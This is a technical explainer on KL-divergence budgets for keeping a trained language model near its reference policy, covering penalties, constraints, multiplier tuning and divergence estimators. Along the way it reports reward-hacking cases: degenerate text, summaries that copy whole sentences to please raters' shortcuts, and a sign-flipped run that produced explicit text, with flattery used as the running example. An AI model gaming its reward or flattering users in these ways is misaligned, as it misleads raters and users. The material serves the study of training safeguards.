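# KL-Divergence Budgets: Limiting How Far an AI System Drifts from Its Reference Policy as It and Its Users Adapt to Each Other

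## Reference policies, KL divergence and systems that adapt with their users

A KL-divergence budget is a limit on how far training may move an AI system's behaviour away from that of a reference system, usually the same system at an earlier stage. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that the statisticians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951. Developers of language models use these limits because they usually have to train against a score that only approximates what they want, and a model that has moved far enough from its starting point can earn a high score with text that nobody wants. Most of what researchers know about these limits comes from models trained against a fixed score, but the people who write to and rate an assistant in daily use also change, partly in response to the assistant.

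### Policies and the divergence between them

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. A reply is a sequence of tokens, so the policy also gives a probability π(y|x) to every whole reply y to a prompt x. The reference policy π0 is the baseline for measuring drift, often a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning.

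For a single prompt, the KL divergence of π from π0 is

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y|x) · ln [ π(y|x) / π0(y|x) ], summed over all replies y.

To calculate the divergence, each reply drawn from π is given a ratio, its probability under π divided by its probability under π0. The divergence is the average of the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72, and equals about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero if the two policies agree and positive otherwise, although the log ratio for one sampled reply can be negative, as *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) notes. For a model that answers many prompts, the divergence is usually averaged over a collection of them.

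Suppose that an assistant, given a user's draft, either opens with praise or goes straight to its comments. The reference policy opens with praise 10% of the time, and after training the share is 50%. Then

KL(π‖π0) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.805 − 0.294 = 0.51 nats.

The KL divergence of 0.51 nats can be read as the average evidence each of the trained assistant's replies gives an observer that it came from the trained policy rather than the reference policy. Ten replies therefore typically favour the trained policy by a factor of about 165.

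Swapping the two policies gives a different result, KL(π0‖π) = 0.37 nats. The gap is modest here and becomes very large when one of the policies almost never does what the other does often:

| Share of replies that open with praise | KL(π‖π0) | KL(π0‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| π0 10%, π 50% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| π0 0.1%, π 50% | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| π0 0%, π 50% | infinite | 0.69 |
| π0 50%, π 0.1% | 0.69 | 2.76 |
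| π0 50%, π 0% | 0.69 | infinite |

KL budgets normally use KL(π‖π0), which averages over what the trained policy does, so it is large when π often does something that was rare under π0, and infinite when π does something that π0 never does. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) gives the formal condition for a finite value: every outcome with positive probability under the first distribution must have positive probability under the second. Language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so in practice the divergence tends to be very large where it might otherwise be infinite.

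Dropping an old behaviour uses much less of the budget than adding a new one. If a behaviour made up a share q of the reference policy's replies, and training removes it while leaving everything else in proportion, KL(π‖π0) is −ln(1 − q). An assistant that used to add a warning to one reply in ten can therefore drop it completely with a divergence of 0.11 nats. The reverse, KL(π0‖π), averages over what the reference policy did, so it becomes large when old behaviour is lost. A budget on KL(π‖π0) thus limits new behaviour more tightly than the loss of old behaviour, which is easy to forget when people describe it as keeping a model "close" to the original.

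### Whole replies, single tokens and intermediate policies

The divergence of a whole reply splits into a sum over its tokens. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, so the log ratio for the reply is the sum of the log ratios for the tokens. Averaging over replies drawn from π gives

The KL divergence of the system's policy π from its reference policy π0 over a whole reply, written KL(π‖π0), is the expected sum of the KL divergences between the two policies' distributions for each token, given the text before it. The expectation is taken over replies sampled from π.

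*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) derives this for texts of a fixed length, and *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks* (2024) proves a version for strings of any length, in which each opening stretch of text is weighted by its probability under the first model. Because of this weighting, the histories in the sum are ones that π itself produces, so a change in the first few tokens also affects which later histories count. Because the divergence is a sum over tokens, a figure in nats is hard to interpret without the length of the reply. A divergence of 0.05 nats per token, hardly noticeable at any one position, adds up to 10 nats over 200 tokens.

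KL divergence also violates the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance from A to C is never longer than the route through B. In the example, the reference policy includes praise in 10% of replies and the final policy in 50%. An intermediate policy with praise in 30% of replies diverges from the reference by 0.15 nats, and the final policy diverges from the intermediate one by 0.09. These add up to 0.24 nats, less than half the final policy's direct divergence from the reference, which is 0.51. Two small divergences therefore do not guarantee a small direct divergence between the first and last policies, which matters when the reference is itself only an imitation of another policy.

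### Why a learned reward needs a brake

Most KL limits on language models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF starts with a model that has already learned to predict text. People compare several replies to the same prompt and choose the best. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score replies, so that the ones people chose tend to score higher. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then gradually adjusts the first model to produce replies with higher scores. The score is a proxy reward that stands in for the true reward, which is the quality people were trying to judge.

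The reward model is trained on only a certain range of text, commonly replies from the original model, so its scores for very different text are extrapolations. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever text scores high, including text that scores high by mistake. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. In a test where the reward was a classifier's estimate that a text sounded like a positive product review, a model trained with no KL term continued a passage of fiction with "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" They give three reasons for adding the term. It keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, it preserves variety in the output, and in their style tasks it supplies part of the goal, since they asked raters to judge only style and relied on the KL term to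 keep the text coherent and relevant.

Penalising divergence from a reference policy is an older idea than RLHF for language models. In control theory, "KL control" is the study of agents that maximise a reward while deviating as little as possible from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied the idea to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, froze one copy as the prior policy, and trained another by reinforcement learning to follow rules of melody, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often. The notes so far were the situation and the next note was the action, as in later work with tokens. In the original network's melodies, 63% of notes belonged to an excessively repeated stretch, and the share fell to almost nothing in all three versions that used the prior. A comparison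 network trained on the rules alone, without the prior, produced notes with an average log probability of −3.65 under the frozen copy. That is about 1 in 38, and there were 38 actions to choose from, so the network was playing at random, judged by what the original had learned from real songs.

Their second experiment, on strings of characters that encode drug-like molecules, went less smoothly. The network could exploit the reward with a lone "N" or a long run of carbon atoms, so the researchers added penalties by hand to rule these out. Even then, the tuned network tended to produce simple, carbon-heavy molecules, and the average on one measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417 while other measures improved. Jaques and colleagues suggest that this was partly because carbon was already very likely under the original network; a reference policy offers little protection against a shortcut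 that is already likely under it.

The next step was to replace written rules with people's reactions. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained chatbots on signals such as the sentiment of users' answers and the length of conversations. The data came from conversations that people had held with more than 40 dialogue models over several months. Because the data was fixed, the learning algorithm could not test unfamiliar replies, and algorithms with this limitation tend to overrate whatever they have little data on. Penalising divergence from a pre-trained model steered the chatbots back towards replies that the data covered.

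Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method from both papers to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They subtracted a penalty proportional to each reply's log ratio from its score, which discouraged divergence but did not cap it. In two tasks, they adjusted the size of the penalty during training to reach a chosen divergence of 10 nats for cheerful continuations and 6 nats for vividly descriptive ones. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so 10 nats is about 0.42 per token. This means that, on a geometric average, the trained model made each token it wrote about one and a half times as likely as the original did. That was enough to allow a large change in style. When the model was tuned on 5,000 human comparisons, raters preferred it to the original in 88% of cases for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

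An accident in the same project shows that a KL penalty can keep a model's output fluent without keeping its content acceptable. A programming error flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. Training therefore kept the model near natural language while pushing it towards whatever the raters liked least. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, in fluent prose, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

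Adding a KL penalty then became routine. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025), which proposes weakening the penalty where the original model is uncertain, says researchers "usually" add it when they fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning.

### When the users change too

A co-adapting system consists of an AI system and its users, each changing in response to the other. For example, a developer might retrain a writing assistant every month on users' ratings. Over the first weeks, users learn that the assistant is good on structure and poor on facts, and they stop asking it about facts. Some learn that asking for harsh criticism gets them more useful comments. Others get used to replies that open with praise and begin to mark down those that don't. The next round of training uses these new requests and ratings, which changes the assistant, and users then adjust to it again.

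There is little direct evidence of the whole loop, but Ziegler and colleagues report some evidence for each half. On the model's side, they asked raters to penalise inaccurate summaries but not copying. The models trained purely by reinforcement learning on the most data came to copy whole sentences, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people, by 96% to 4% on Reddit posts and 84% to 16% on news articles. The researchers suspect that some raters used copying as a quick test of accuracy, in which case the policy had adapted to the raters' habit. On the human side, an early version of the project asked for ratings from 1 to 10, and the scores drifted during training as raters adjusted to the changing policy's output. This evidence is a single remark in an appendix, without figures, and it concerns paid raters, so it cannot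 show whether ordinary users shift in the same way or by how much. The 2019 chatbot study leaves out the human half, since its training data could not change in response to the new policy.

In such a system it is easy to confuse the size of an update, the distance from a fixed reference, and the change in the users. The size of an update is the divergence between one version of the policy and the next. Some well-known algorithms limit this divergence. Jaques and colleagues give the example of Trust Region Policy Optimization, which keeps each new policy close to the previous one. Such a limit slows the policy's change but may not limit how far it eventually moves. If the share of replies that open with praise rises from 10% to 50% in four updates of ten percentage points, the updates measure 0.044, 0.028, 0.023 and 0.020 nats. Each would pass a per-update limit of 0.05 nats, but the last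 policy is 0.51 nats from the first.

Distance from a fixed reference, KL(π‖π0), measures that accumulated drift. It does not show how quickly the policy drifted, and it is the same for a policy that has settled as for one that keeps changing while staying equally far from π0.

Users can change what they ask, how they rate replies and what they do with them, even while the developer leaves the policy untouched. A limit on the policy's divergence does not directly limit these changes, but they can alter the measured divergence, because it is an average over prompts. Suppose the trained assistant differs from its reference by 0.51 nats on requests for feedback and not at all on other requests. If requests for feedback make up 20% of the total, the average divergence is 0.10 nats. If users come to like the feedback and the share grows to 60%, the average rises to 0.31 nats without any change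 to the model.

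## Penalty, constraint and the multiplier that links them

A developer can limit a policy's divergence by putting a price on it or by setting a cap. With a penalty, training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r] − β · KL(π‖π0),

where E[r] is the average reward of the replies that π produces and β is the price of one nat, in units of reward. With a constraint, training maximises

E[r], subject to KL(π‖π0) ≤ ε.

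Strictly speaking, only the constraint is a budget. For a fixed reward, though, the penalty and the constraint have the same solutions, and every budget tight enough to affect the solution corresponds to one penalty coefficient. The coefficient that matches a given budget can change when the reward changes, and the reward keeps changing in a system that continues to learn from its users.

### The common solution

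Take a single prompt, and assume that training can reach any policy at all. For a given β, define the policy

π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β), summed over all replies y.

This is an exponential tilt of the reference. It multiplies each reply's reference probability by a factor that grows with the reply's reward, then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. The factor grows faster with reward when β is low.

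To see that no policy does better under the penalty, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = β · ln[π*(y)/π0(y)] + β · ln Z. Substituting this for r in the penalised objective makes the π0 terms cancel, and what remains is

E[r] − β · KL(π‖π0) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The term β · ln Z is the same for every π. The KL divergence in the other term reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so only π* maximizes the objective.

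Suppose π*, the policy that maximises the penalised objective, lies exactly ε nats from the reference. A policy that earned more reward without diverging further would beat π* on that objective, which is impossible. So π* also solves the constrained problem with a budget of ε.

Each budget matches only one β. Kim and Sreenath (2026) prove this for a robotics problem in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*. They train a controller on simulated environments while an adversary shifts weight towards those in which the controller does badly, and a KL budget limits how far the weights may move from their starting values. Apart from a change of sign, the mathematics is the same. In the notation used here, their result is that the derivative of the divergence with respect to 1/β is (1/β) times the variance of the reward under π*. The variance is positive unless every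 reply that π* might give earns the same reward, so lowering β always increases the divergence, and no two values of β give the same divergence.

As β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring replies, and its divergence rises toward a limit of ln(1/q), where q is the total probability the reference policy gives those replies. The divergence has this limit whenever the set of options is finite, as Kim and Sreenath's calculation for an adversary that picks only the worst case shows, although they call it "unbounded" in one passage. A budget above ln(1/q) never constrains the policy, so its multiplier is zero.

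With only a few options, finding the β for a given budget is easy. Kim and Sreenath use bisection. They try a value, check whether the divergence is too large or too small, and halve the interval. For a language model, Z is a sum over every possible reply, which nobody can compute, so training has to approach the tilted policy in small steps. Any search for the right β has to happen during those steps.

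### A flattering assistant

Suppose an assistant's reference policy flatters the user in 5% of replies, and a flattering reply earns a reward of 1 while a plain one earns 0. The tilt then multiplies the odds of flattery, initially 5 to 95, by exp(1/β).

At β = 0.5 the factor is e², or 7.39. The share of flattering replies rises to 28.0%, and the divergence is 0.28 nats. Halving β to 0.25 squares the factor, to 54.6, which raises the share to 74.2% and the divergence to 1.66 nats. A budget of 0.1 nats allows a share of up to 17.3%, the same share that a penalty with β = 0.72 produces. The divergence is largest when every reply flatters, at ln 20, or 3.00 nats.

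When the policy uses its whole budget, the β of 0.72 is also the rate at which the average reward rises per extra nat. Raising the budget from 0.10 to 0.11 nats therefore adds about 0.007 to the average reward, which means about 0.7 percentage points more flattery.

If flattery earns −1 instead, the same budget does not bind. Eliminating flattery uses only 0.05 nats, so training under the constraint removes it completely. The penalty with β = 0.5 still leaves flattery in 0.7% of replies.

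### When the reward changes

Multiplying every reward by some factor has the same effect on the tilt as dividing β by that factor. A penalty's effect therefore depends on the scale of the reward, unlike a constraint's. The table keeps the reference at 5% and varies only the reward for flattery.

| Reward for flattery | Penalty, β = 0.5: share and divergence | Budget of 0.1 nats: share and divergence | β that matches the budget |
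|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.1%, 0.00001 nats | 17.3%, 0.1 nats | 0.0072 |
| 1 | 28.0%, 0.28 nats | 17.3%, 0.1 nats | 0.72 |
| 2 | 74.2%, 1.66 nats | 17.3%, 0.1 nats | 1.45 |
| 10 | over 99.9%, 3.00 nats | 17.3%, 0.1 nats | 7.2 |

Under the penalty, the policy moves further from the reference when there is more reward to gain, and the distance is not fixed in advance. The three nats in the last row are a ceiling only because the reference already produced flattery one time in twenty. If the best-scoring reply had a probability of e^−100 under the reference, the ceiling would be 100 nats. The policy can therefore drift further as soon as ratings shift. If users come to value flattery twice as highly and β stays the same, the share of flattering replies rises from 28% to 74%.

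The constraint has the opposite weakness. Under it, the policy uses the whole budget to gain even a tiny reward advantage. If the advantage is exactly zero, every policy within the budget is equally good. A reward model that mistakenly rates flattery 0.01 higher will more than triple the rate of flattery, just as one with a strong and well-founded preference would. A real training run may end before the policy uses the whole budget, since it learns slowly from small reward differences, but that depends on the length of the run and not on the budget.

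Budgets also have the practical advantage of being comparable across projects. The scale of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so a β of 0.5 can allow different amounts of drift in two projects, whereas 0.1 nats is the same divergence in both.

The limit can apply to the average across prompts or to each prompt separately, and this changes how far the policy drifts on different prompts. Suppose that flattery earns a reward of 1 on the half of prompts that request feedback and 0.1 on the rest. With an average budget of 0.1 nats, a single β of about 0.57 applies to every prompt. Flattery rises to 23.6% on requests for feedback and 5.9% elsewhere, and nearly all of the divergence comes from the requests for feedback. With a separate budget of 0.1 nats for each prompt, flattery rises to 17.3% on both kinds of prompt, but each kind needs its own multiplier. Kim and Sreenath use separate budgets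 in one part of their system, where the adversary gets a new budget for each situation and action. Solving for so many multipliers is slow, so they train a network to predict them.

Some researchers also use the word "budget" for a penalty coefficient that varies. In *ARES*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) train models that reason about text and images to think at length only about hard problems. They set a baseline coefficient β according to a problem's difficulty and lower it where the model stays uncertain over several consecutive tokens. They call this a KL budget, but it doesn't limit the total divergence, so a developer can't use it to determine how far the model can move. The varying coefficient seems to help with accuracy, which averaged 54.7% over four benchmarks of mathematical problems with images, compared with 53.4% for a model trained with a standard algorithm.

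### Steering the coefficient

A fixed β is hard to choose because one value has to serve the whole of training. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, had this problem when they trained a language model to hold conversations. Once the model had found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty became too small to matter. When they raised β to a level that could have stopped this, the model never learned anything. Early in training the available gains are small, as in the table's top row, so a β large enough to hold back a much more rewarding strategy later lets the policy move almost no distance from the reference.

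One remedy is to adjust the coefficient β during training. Ziegler and colleagues did this in the two tasks where they aimed for 10 and 6 nats. After each batch, they calculated the relative error, (KL − target)/target, and clipped it to between −0.2 and 0.2. They multiplied β by 1 plus a tenth of the result, so if the divergence is 15% above the target, β rises by 1.5%.

Because of the cut-off, β never changes by more than 2% at a time, which keeps training smooth but makes the response slow. Doubling β takes at least 35 updates and raising it tenfold takes at least 117, however far the policy has strayed, and until then the divergence can stay well above the target. The rule also lowers β when the divergence is below the target, so the policy moves outwards even if there is little to gain. In the flattery example with a reward of 0.01, β would shrink from 0.5 to 0.0072 over at least about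 210 updates, and flattery would end up at 17.3%. The method therefore turns the penalty into something like a constraint, with a target that the policy is supposed to reach.

Projected dual ascent follows more directly from the constrained problem. It starts from a multiplier λ, which does the work of β, and after each round of training applies the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + step · (KL − ε)).

The multiplier λ rises while the policy is over budget, falls while it is under, and settles only when the divergence equals the budget or λ has reached zero. The "projection" takes the maximum with zero, because a negative λ would reward the policy for diverging. *Co-Alignment* (Li and Song, 2025) applies this rule to an AI agent and a human surrogate, a network that stands in for a person, as they learn to work together. Each has its own budget and multiplier.

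In the flattery example with a budget of 0.1 nats, suppose that λ starts at 0.25, so the divergence is 1.66 nats, and that the policy has time to adjust fully after each update. With a step of 0.2, the first three updates are

0.25 + 0.2 · (1.66 − 0.10) = 0.56

0.56 + 0.2 · (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.58

0.58 + 0.2 · (0.18 − 0.10) = 0.60.

The right value is 0.72, so λ is approaching it, but slowly. A larger step has a different problem:

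| | Step 0.2: λ | Flattery | KL | Step 1: λ | Flattery | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 74% | 1.66 | 0.25 | 74% | 1.66 |
| Update 1 | 0.56 | 24% | 0.20 | 1.81 | 8% | 0.01 |
| Update 2 | 0.58 | 23% | 0.18 | 1.72 | 9% | 0.01 |
| Update 3 | 0.60 | 22% | 0.17 | 1.64 | 9% | 0.01 |

With a step of 1, λ overshoots immediately and then falls slowly, and it is still at 1.08 after the tenth update. A policy can be over budget by many times ε, but never under by more than ε, because KL cannot be negative. A small budget therefore lets λ rise quickly but fall only slowly. With a step above about 5.3, λ in this example oscillates around the right value and never settles.

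Real training oscillates more easily than this, because the policy does not adjust fully between updates. While the policy is still returning to the budget, λ keeps rising even after it is high enough. The policy then ends up well inside the budget, and λ slowly falls. If the policy stays inside for long, λ can reach zero, which removes the penalty. If a change in ratings then favours some new behaviour, the policy can go over budget before λ has built up again. Ziegler's rule has a milder form of this weakness, since its β can become very small and climbs back by 2% at a time, but never reaches zero.

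None of this limits the size of a single training step. That requires per-update limits, such as those in Trust Region Policy Optimization and its successor, Proximal Policy Optimization.

### Charging only the excess

An ordinary penalty charges for the first nat as much as for the last, so it holds the policy back even when there is plenty of budget left. A hinge penalty charges only for divergence above the budget:

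E[r] − λ · max(0, KL − ε).

Inside the budget, the policy can follow the reward without penalty. Whether it goes over depends on how λ compares with the β that matches the budget, which is 0.72 in the example. If λ is at least 0.72, the penalty for going over outweighs the extra reward, and the best policy stops exactly at 0.1 nats. If λ is 0.5, going over is worthwhile, and the best policy moves to 28.0% flattery and 0.28 nats. An ordinary penalty of 0.5 would produce the same policy, so leaving the first 0.1 nats unpenalized makes no difference to the outcome.

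A developer therefore does not need the exact multiplier, only one that is large enough, which is an advantage over an ordinary penalty. But how large it must be still depends on the reward. If the reward for flattery doubles, the threshold also doubles, to 1.45, and a coefficient of 1 is no longer enough.

Squaring the excess makes the penalty grow gradually from zero, which avoids a sudden jump at the boundary. But because a small excess adds almost no penalty, the policy always goes at least slightly over budget if the reward pushes it that way. In the example, λ · max(0, KL − ε)² with λ = 1 leads to 31% flattery and a divergence of 0.34 nats, more than three times the budget. Bringing the divergence down to 0.104 takes a λ of 100. Kim and Sreenath use a squared hinge to train the network that predicts their multipliers, but they also use bisection to bring each predicted multiplier back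 within the budget.

Li and Song combine a plain hinge with dual ascent. Their objective multiplies the excess divergence by λ, which they adjust according to the gap between the divergence and the budget. In theory this removes one cause of oscillation. When λ has grown too large, an ordinary penalty pushes the policy deep inside the budget, whereas a hinge is zero there. However, the hinge's force switches on and off at the boundary, and the switch is more abrupt when λ is larger. It is hard to judge whether the combination kept the agents within their budgets, because Li and Song do not report the budgets in nats, the step size or the divergence at the end of training. They conclude that the constraints "successfully enabled controlled co-evolution", but their evidence is about how well the agents performed.

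### Building the limit into the network

All these methods work through the training objective, so a large enough reward can temporarily outweigh them, and they have no effect after training ends. After having trouble with fixed penalties, Cohen and colleagues built the limit into the policy. Their network takes the remaining budget as an input, and the network's structure determines how much divergence the next token may have.

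The network sits on top of a frozen language model, which is also the reference. For each token it produces two things: a proposed set of adjustments to the reference's probabilities, and a number between 0 and 1 that says what fraction of the remaining budget to use on this token. The fraction starts at about one sixteenth. The program then mixes the two distributions,

π = α · proposal + (1 − α) · reference,

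and searches for the α at which the divergence of the mixture equals the allotted amount. At α = 0 the mixture is the reference itself and the divergence is zero, and it rises steadily with α, so a binary search finds the right value quickly. If even the full proposal diverges by less than the allotted amount, the program uses the proposal as it is. After drawing a token, it subtracts that token's log ratio from the account and goes on to the next.

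The budget covers a whole conversation and was 10 or 20 nats in the researchers' experiments. They raised it gradually from zero during the first half of training, so the network learned to work with a small budget before it had a large one. The method has no multiplier to tune or to lag behind, and a high reward cannot outweigh the limit. The limit also applies to prompts that never came up in training, because the program enforces it every time the model writes.

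The divergence can exceed the budget, although Cohen and colleagues say the design ensures that it does not. The design subtracts the log ratio of each sampled token from the remaining budget, and when that ratio is negative, the remaining budget grows. Suppose the budget is 1 nat and the reference chooses between a flattering and a plain word with probabilities of 5% and 95%. The network moves both to 50%, a divergence of 0.83 nats, which is within the limit. If the flattering word comes up, its log ratio of 2.30 reduces the remaining budget to −1.30 nats, and the rest of the reply has to follow the reference. If the plain word comes up, its log ratio of −0.64 raises the remaining budget to 1.64 nats, nearly all of which the network can use on the next word. Each outcome occurs half the time, so the divergence of the whole reply can approach 0.83 + 0.5 · 1.64 = 1.65 nats, over the budget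 of 1.

The gap should be smaller when each token uses only a small part of the budget. The program already has both distributions, so it could close the gap by subtracting the divergence between them at each token, here 0.83 nats, whichever word comes up. No reply could then exceed the budget, so the average over replies couldn't either.

A hard budget has drawbacks even when the divergence is tracked correctly. The reference model must run alongside the policy whenever the system is in use, which takes little extra compute in this design only because the network is a thin layer on top of the reference. The network can also save most of its budget for a few decisive tokens, and the budget doesn't affect which tokens those are.

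## Measuring the divergence during training and use

To keep a policy within a budget, developers need to measure its current divergence from the reference policy. They cannot calculate this exactly for whole replies, because the definition sums over every possible reply, and a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10^1000 different replies of 200 tokens. For a single token the sum has only 100,000 terms, so developers can calculate the next token's divergence exactly, given the text so far, but there are far too many possible preceding texts to repeat this for all of them. Developers therefore sample replies from the policy, compare the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy assign to the tokens in each reply, and average the results.

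### Two estimates from the same tokens

The simplest estimate, K1, is the log ratio of the token that the policy happened to sample. John Schulman described an alternative, K3, in 2020. If r is the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy, then

K1 = −ln r and K3 = r − 1 − ln r.

Here are both for a reply of three tokens:

| Token | Probability under π | Probability under π0 | r | K1 | K3 |
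|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 60% | 50% | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 10% | 25% | 2.50 | −0.92 | 0.58 |
| Whole reply | | | | 0.88 | 1.41 |

The totals differ because each is a noisy estimate from one reply, but their averages over many replies agree. The average of r under the policy is Σ π · (π0/π) = Σ π0 = 1, so the extra r − 1 in K3 averages to zero. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) lists both as unbiased and notes that K1, unlike K3, can be negative for a single token.

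K3 often varies less than K1. For example, when the share of replies that open with praise rises from 10% to 50%, the true divergence is 0.51 nats. K1 gives 1.61 for a reply with praise and −0.59 for one without, while K3 gives 0.81 and 0.21. The standard deviation is 1.10 nats for K1 and 0.30 for K3.

K3 does much worse when the policy has almost stopped doing something. If praise falls from 50% of replies to 0.1%, the true divergence is 0.69 nats, and K1 gives 0.69 for nearly every reply. K3 gives 0.19 for the 999 replies in 1,000 without praise and 493 for the one with it. A batch of 200 replies has an 82% chance of containing no praise, in which case the K3 estimate is less than a third of the true divergence.

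Developers normally apply K3 to each token and add up the results, because r grows exponentially with the log ratio. For a whole reply that is 20 nats more likely under the reference, r would be about 485 million. Diffusion language models face this problem because they don't write strictly from left to right, so their training objective in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) works with whole replies. The paper replaces K3 with K2, which is half the square of the log ratio. K2 is a biased estimate of the divergence, but its derivative gives the correct gradient for training, so it is better suited to penalizing divergence than to monitoring it.

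### How an unbiased estimate can give a biased gradient

Training changes the model's parameters along a gradient, the direction in which the objective improves fastest. Changing the parameters affects the average divergence estimate over sampled replies by altering both the estimate for each reply and how often the policy gives that reply. The correct gradient of this average has a term for each effect, but training programs often include only one.

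Which term of the divergence's gradient a training program includes depends on where the programmer puts the divergence estimate. If the estimate goes into the reward, the program treats it as a fixed number and only changes how often the policy gives the reply. If it goes into the loss, which the program differentiates, the program only includes how the estimate changes for replies already sampled, because automatic differentiation cannot capture the parameters' effect on the sampling.

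*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) derives the gradient for K1 and K3 in each position. The praise example, with a reference share of 10%, shows how these gradients differ. The middle columns give the average gradient of the penalty with respect to the share of praise. The penalty pushes the share down when this gradient is positive and up when it is negative.

| Estimate and position | Gradient when π praises 50% | Gradient when π praises 1% | Language-model training in the study |
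|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 2.20 | −2.40 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | 0.60 | 6.69 | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | 1.60 | −9.09 | Stable |

Only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient. With K1 in the loss, the gradient term for each sampled reply lowers that reply's probability, but these terms cancel on average because the probabilities must add up to 1. The penalty therefore doesn't limit the policy's drift, even though the training log shows a valid estimate of the divergence and the settings list a β. Dual ascent cannot fix this, because it keeps raising λ while the policy is over budget, and a larger λ amplifies the noise in the gradient without limiting the drift.

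Putting K3 in the loss restrains a different quantity, because its average gradient is that of the forward KL divergence, KL(π0‖π), at each token, with the preceding text drawn from π. In the example, this gradient pushes in the right direction, but too weakly against new praise and almost four times too strongly against the loss of old praise.

Using K3 in the reward can push the policy away from the reference. K3 is never negative, so it penalizes even replies that the policy gives less often than the reference does. When praise has fallen to 1% of replies, a reply with praise gets a penalty of 6.70 and one without gets almost none, so training makes praise rarer still. K1 would give the reply with praise a bonus of 2.30.

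With either K1 or K3, putting the estimate in both the reward and the loss restores the full gradient, as long as the replies come from the current policy.

### What happened in training

Shah and colleagues then trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 7,500 mathematics problems. A program checked the final answers and gave the reward. The reference was each model before this training, and they set β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

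With K3 in the reward, accuracy collapsed partly or completely in both models at every β. With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every value except 0.1, and Qwen was unstable at 1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and did about as well as without a penalty, as expected from a gradient of zero. The paper's text contradicts its graph caption on the two values in between. Shah and colleagues suggest that noise from the useless penalty term caused the instability.

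The other two settings were stable, and K1 in the reward gave better results than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the relative improvement for Qwen averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology, which were not part of the training. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. In a shorter test with Qwen, using either estimate in both the reward and the loss also gave better results than using K3 in the loss alone, which supports the explanation that the biased gradient was the cause.

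Accuracy is a poor measure of how well each setting would keep a policy within a budget, and the study didn't set a budget. Accuracy fell as β rose, and when the researchers trained a smaller model to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the run with no penalty did best. They found that KL(π0‖π) stayed lower with K3 in the loss, as expected from K3's gradient, but said this did not explain the difference in accuracy.

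Large training runs often use replies from a slightly older version of the policy to avoid waiting for new ones. With these older replies, none of the four settings gives an unbiased gradient. Shah and colleagues tested this case with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with a β of only 0.005. Training was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but unstable with K1 in the loss, K3 in the reward, or no penalty. A penalty can therefore help stabilize training even when its gradient is biased.

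### Corrections and omissions in recent models

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) includes the K3 estimate of KL divergence in the loss and corrects it for replies written by an older version of the policy. The correction multiplies each token's K3 value by the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one.

Suppose an older policy sampled a token with a probability of 10%, and the current policy now gives it 1% and the reference policy 20%. Uncorrected K3 pushes the token's log probability back up with a weight of r − 1 = 19, and this weight grows without limit as the current probability shrinks. The correction reduces the weight to 0.1 · ln 20 = 0.30. DeepSeek says the large weights made updates noisy and degraded sample quality over time.

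The corrected gradient is unbiased for each token given the text before it, but it is biased for the whole reply because it leaves out how a change in early tokens alters the text that follows.

Other developers drop the penalty, at least for reasoning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* notes that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on another open model, removes it from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement", and *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives two more examples, DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero. These methods still clip the ratio between successive policies, but many small updates can add up to a large drift. In the last stage of training, GLM-5's developers pull the model back toward an earlier version by using each token's log ratio to that version as the training signal, so that the model recovers skills it lost earlier.

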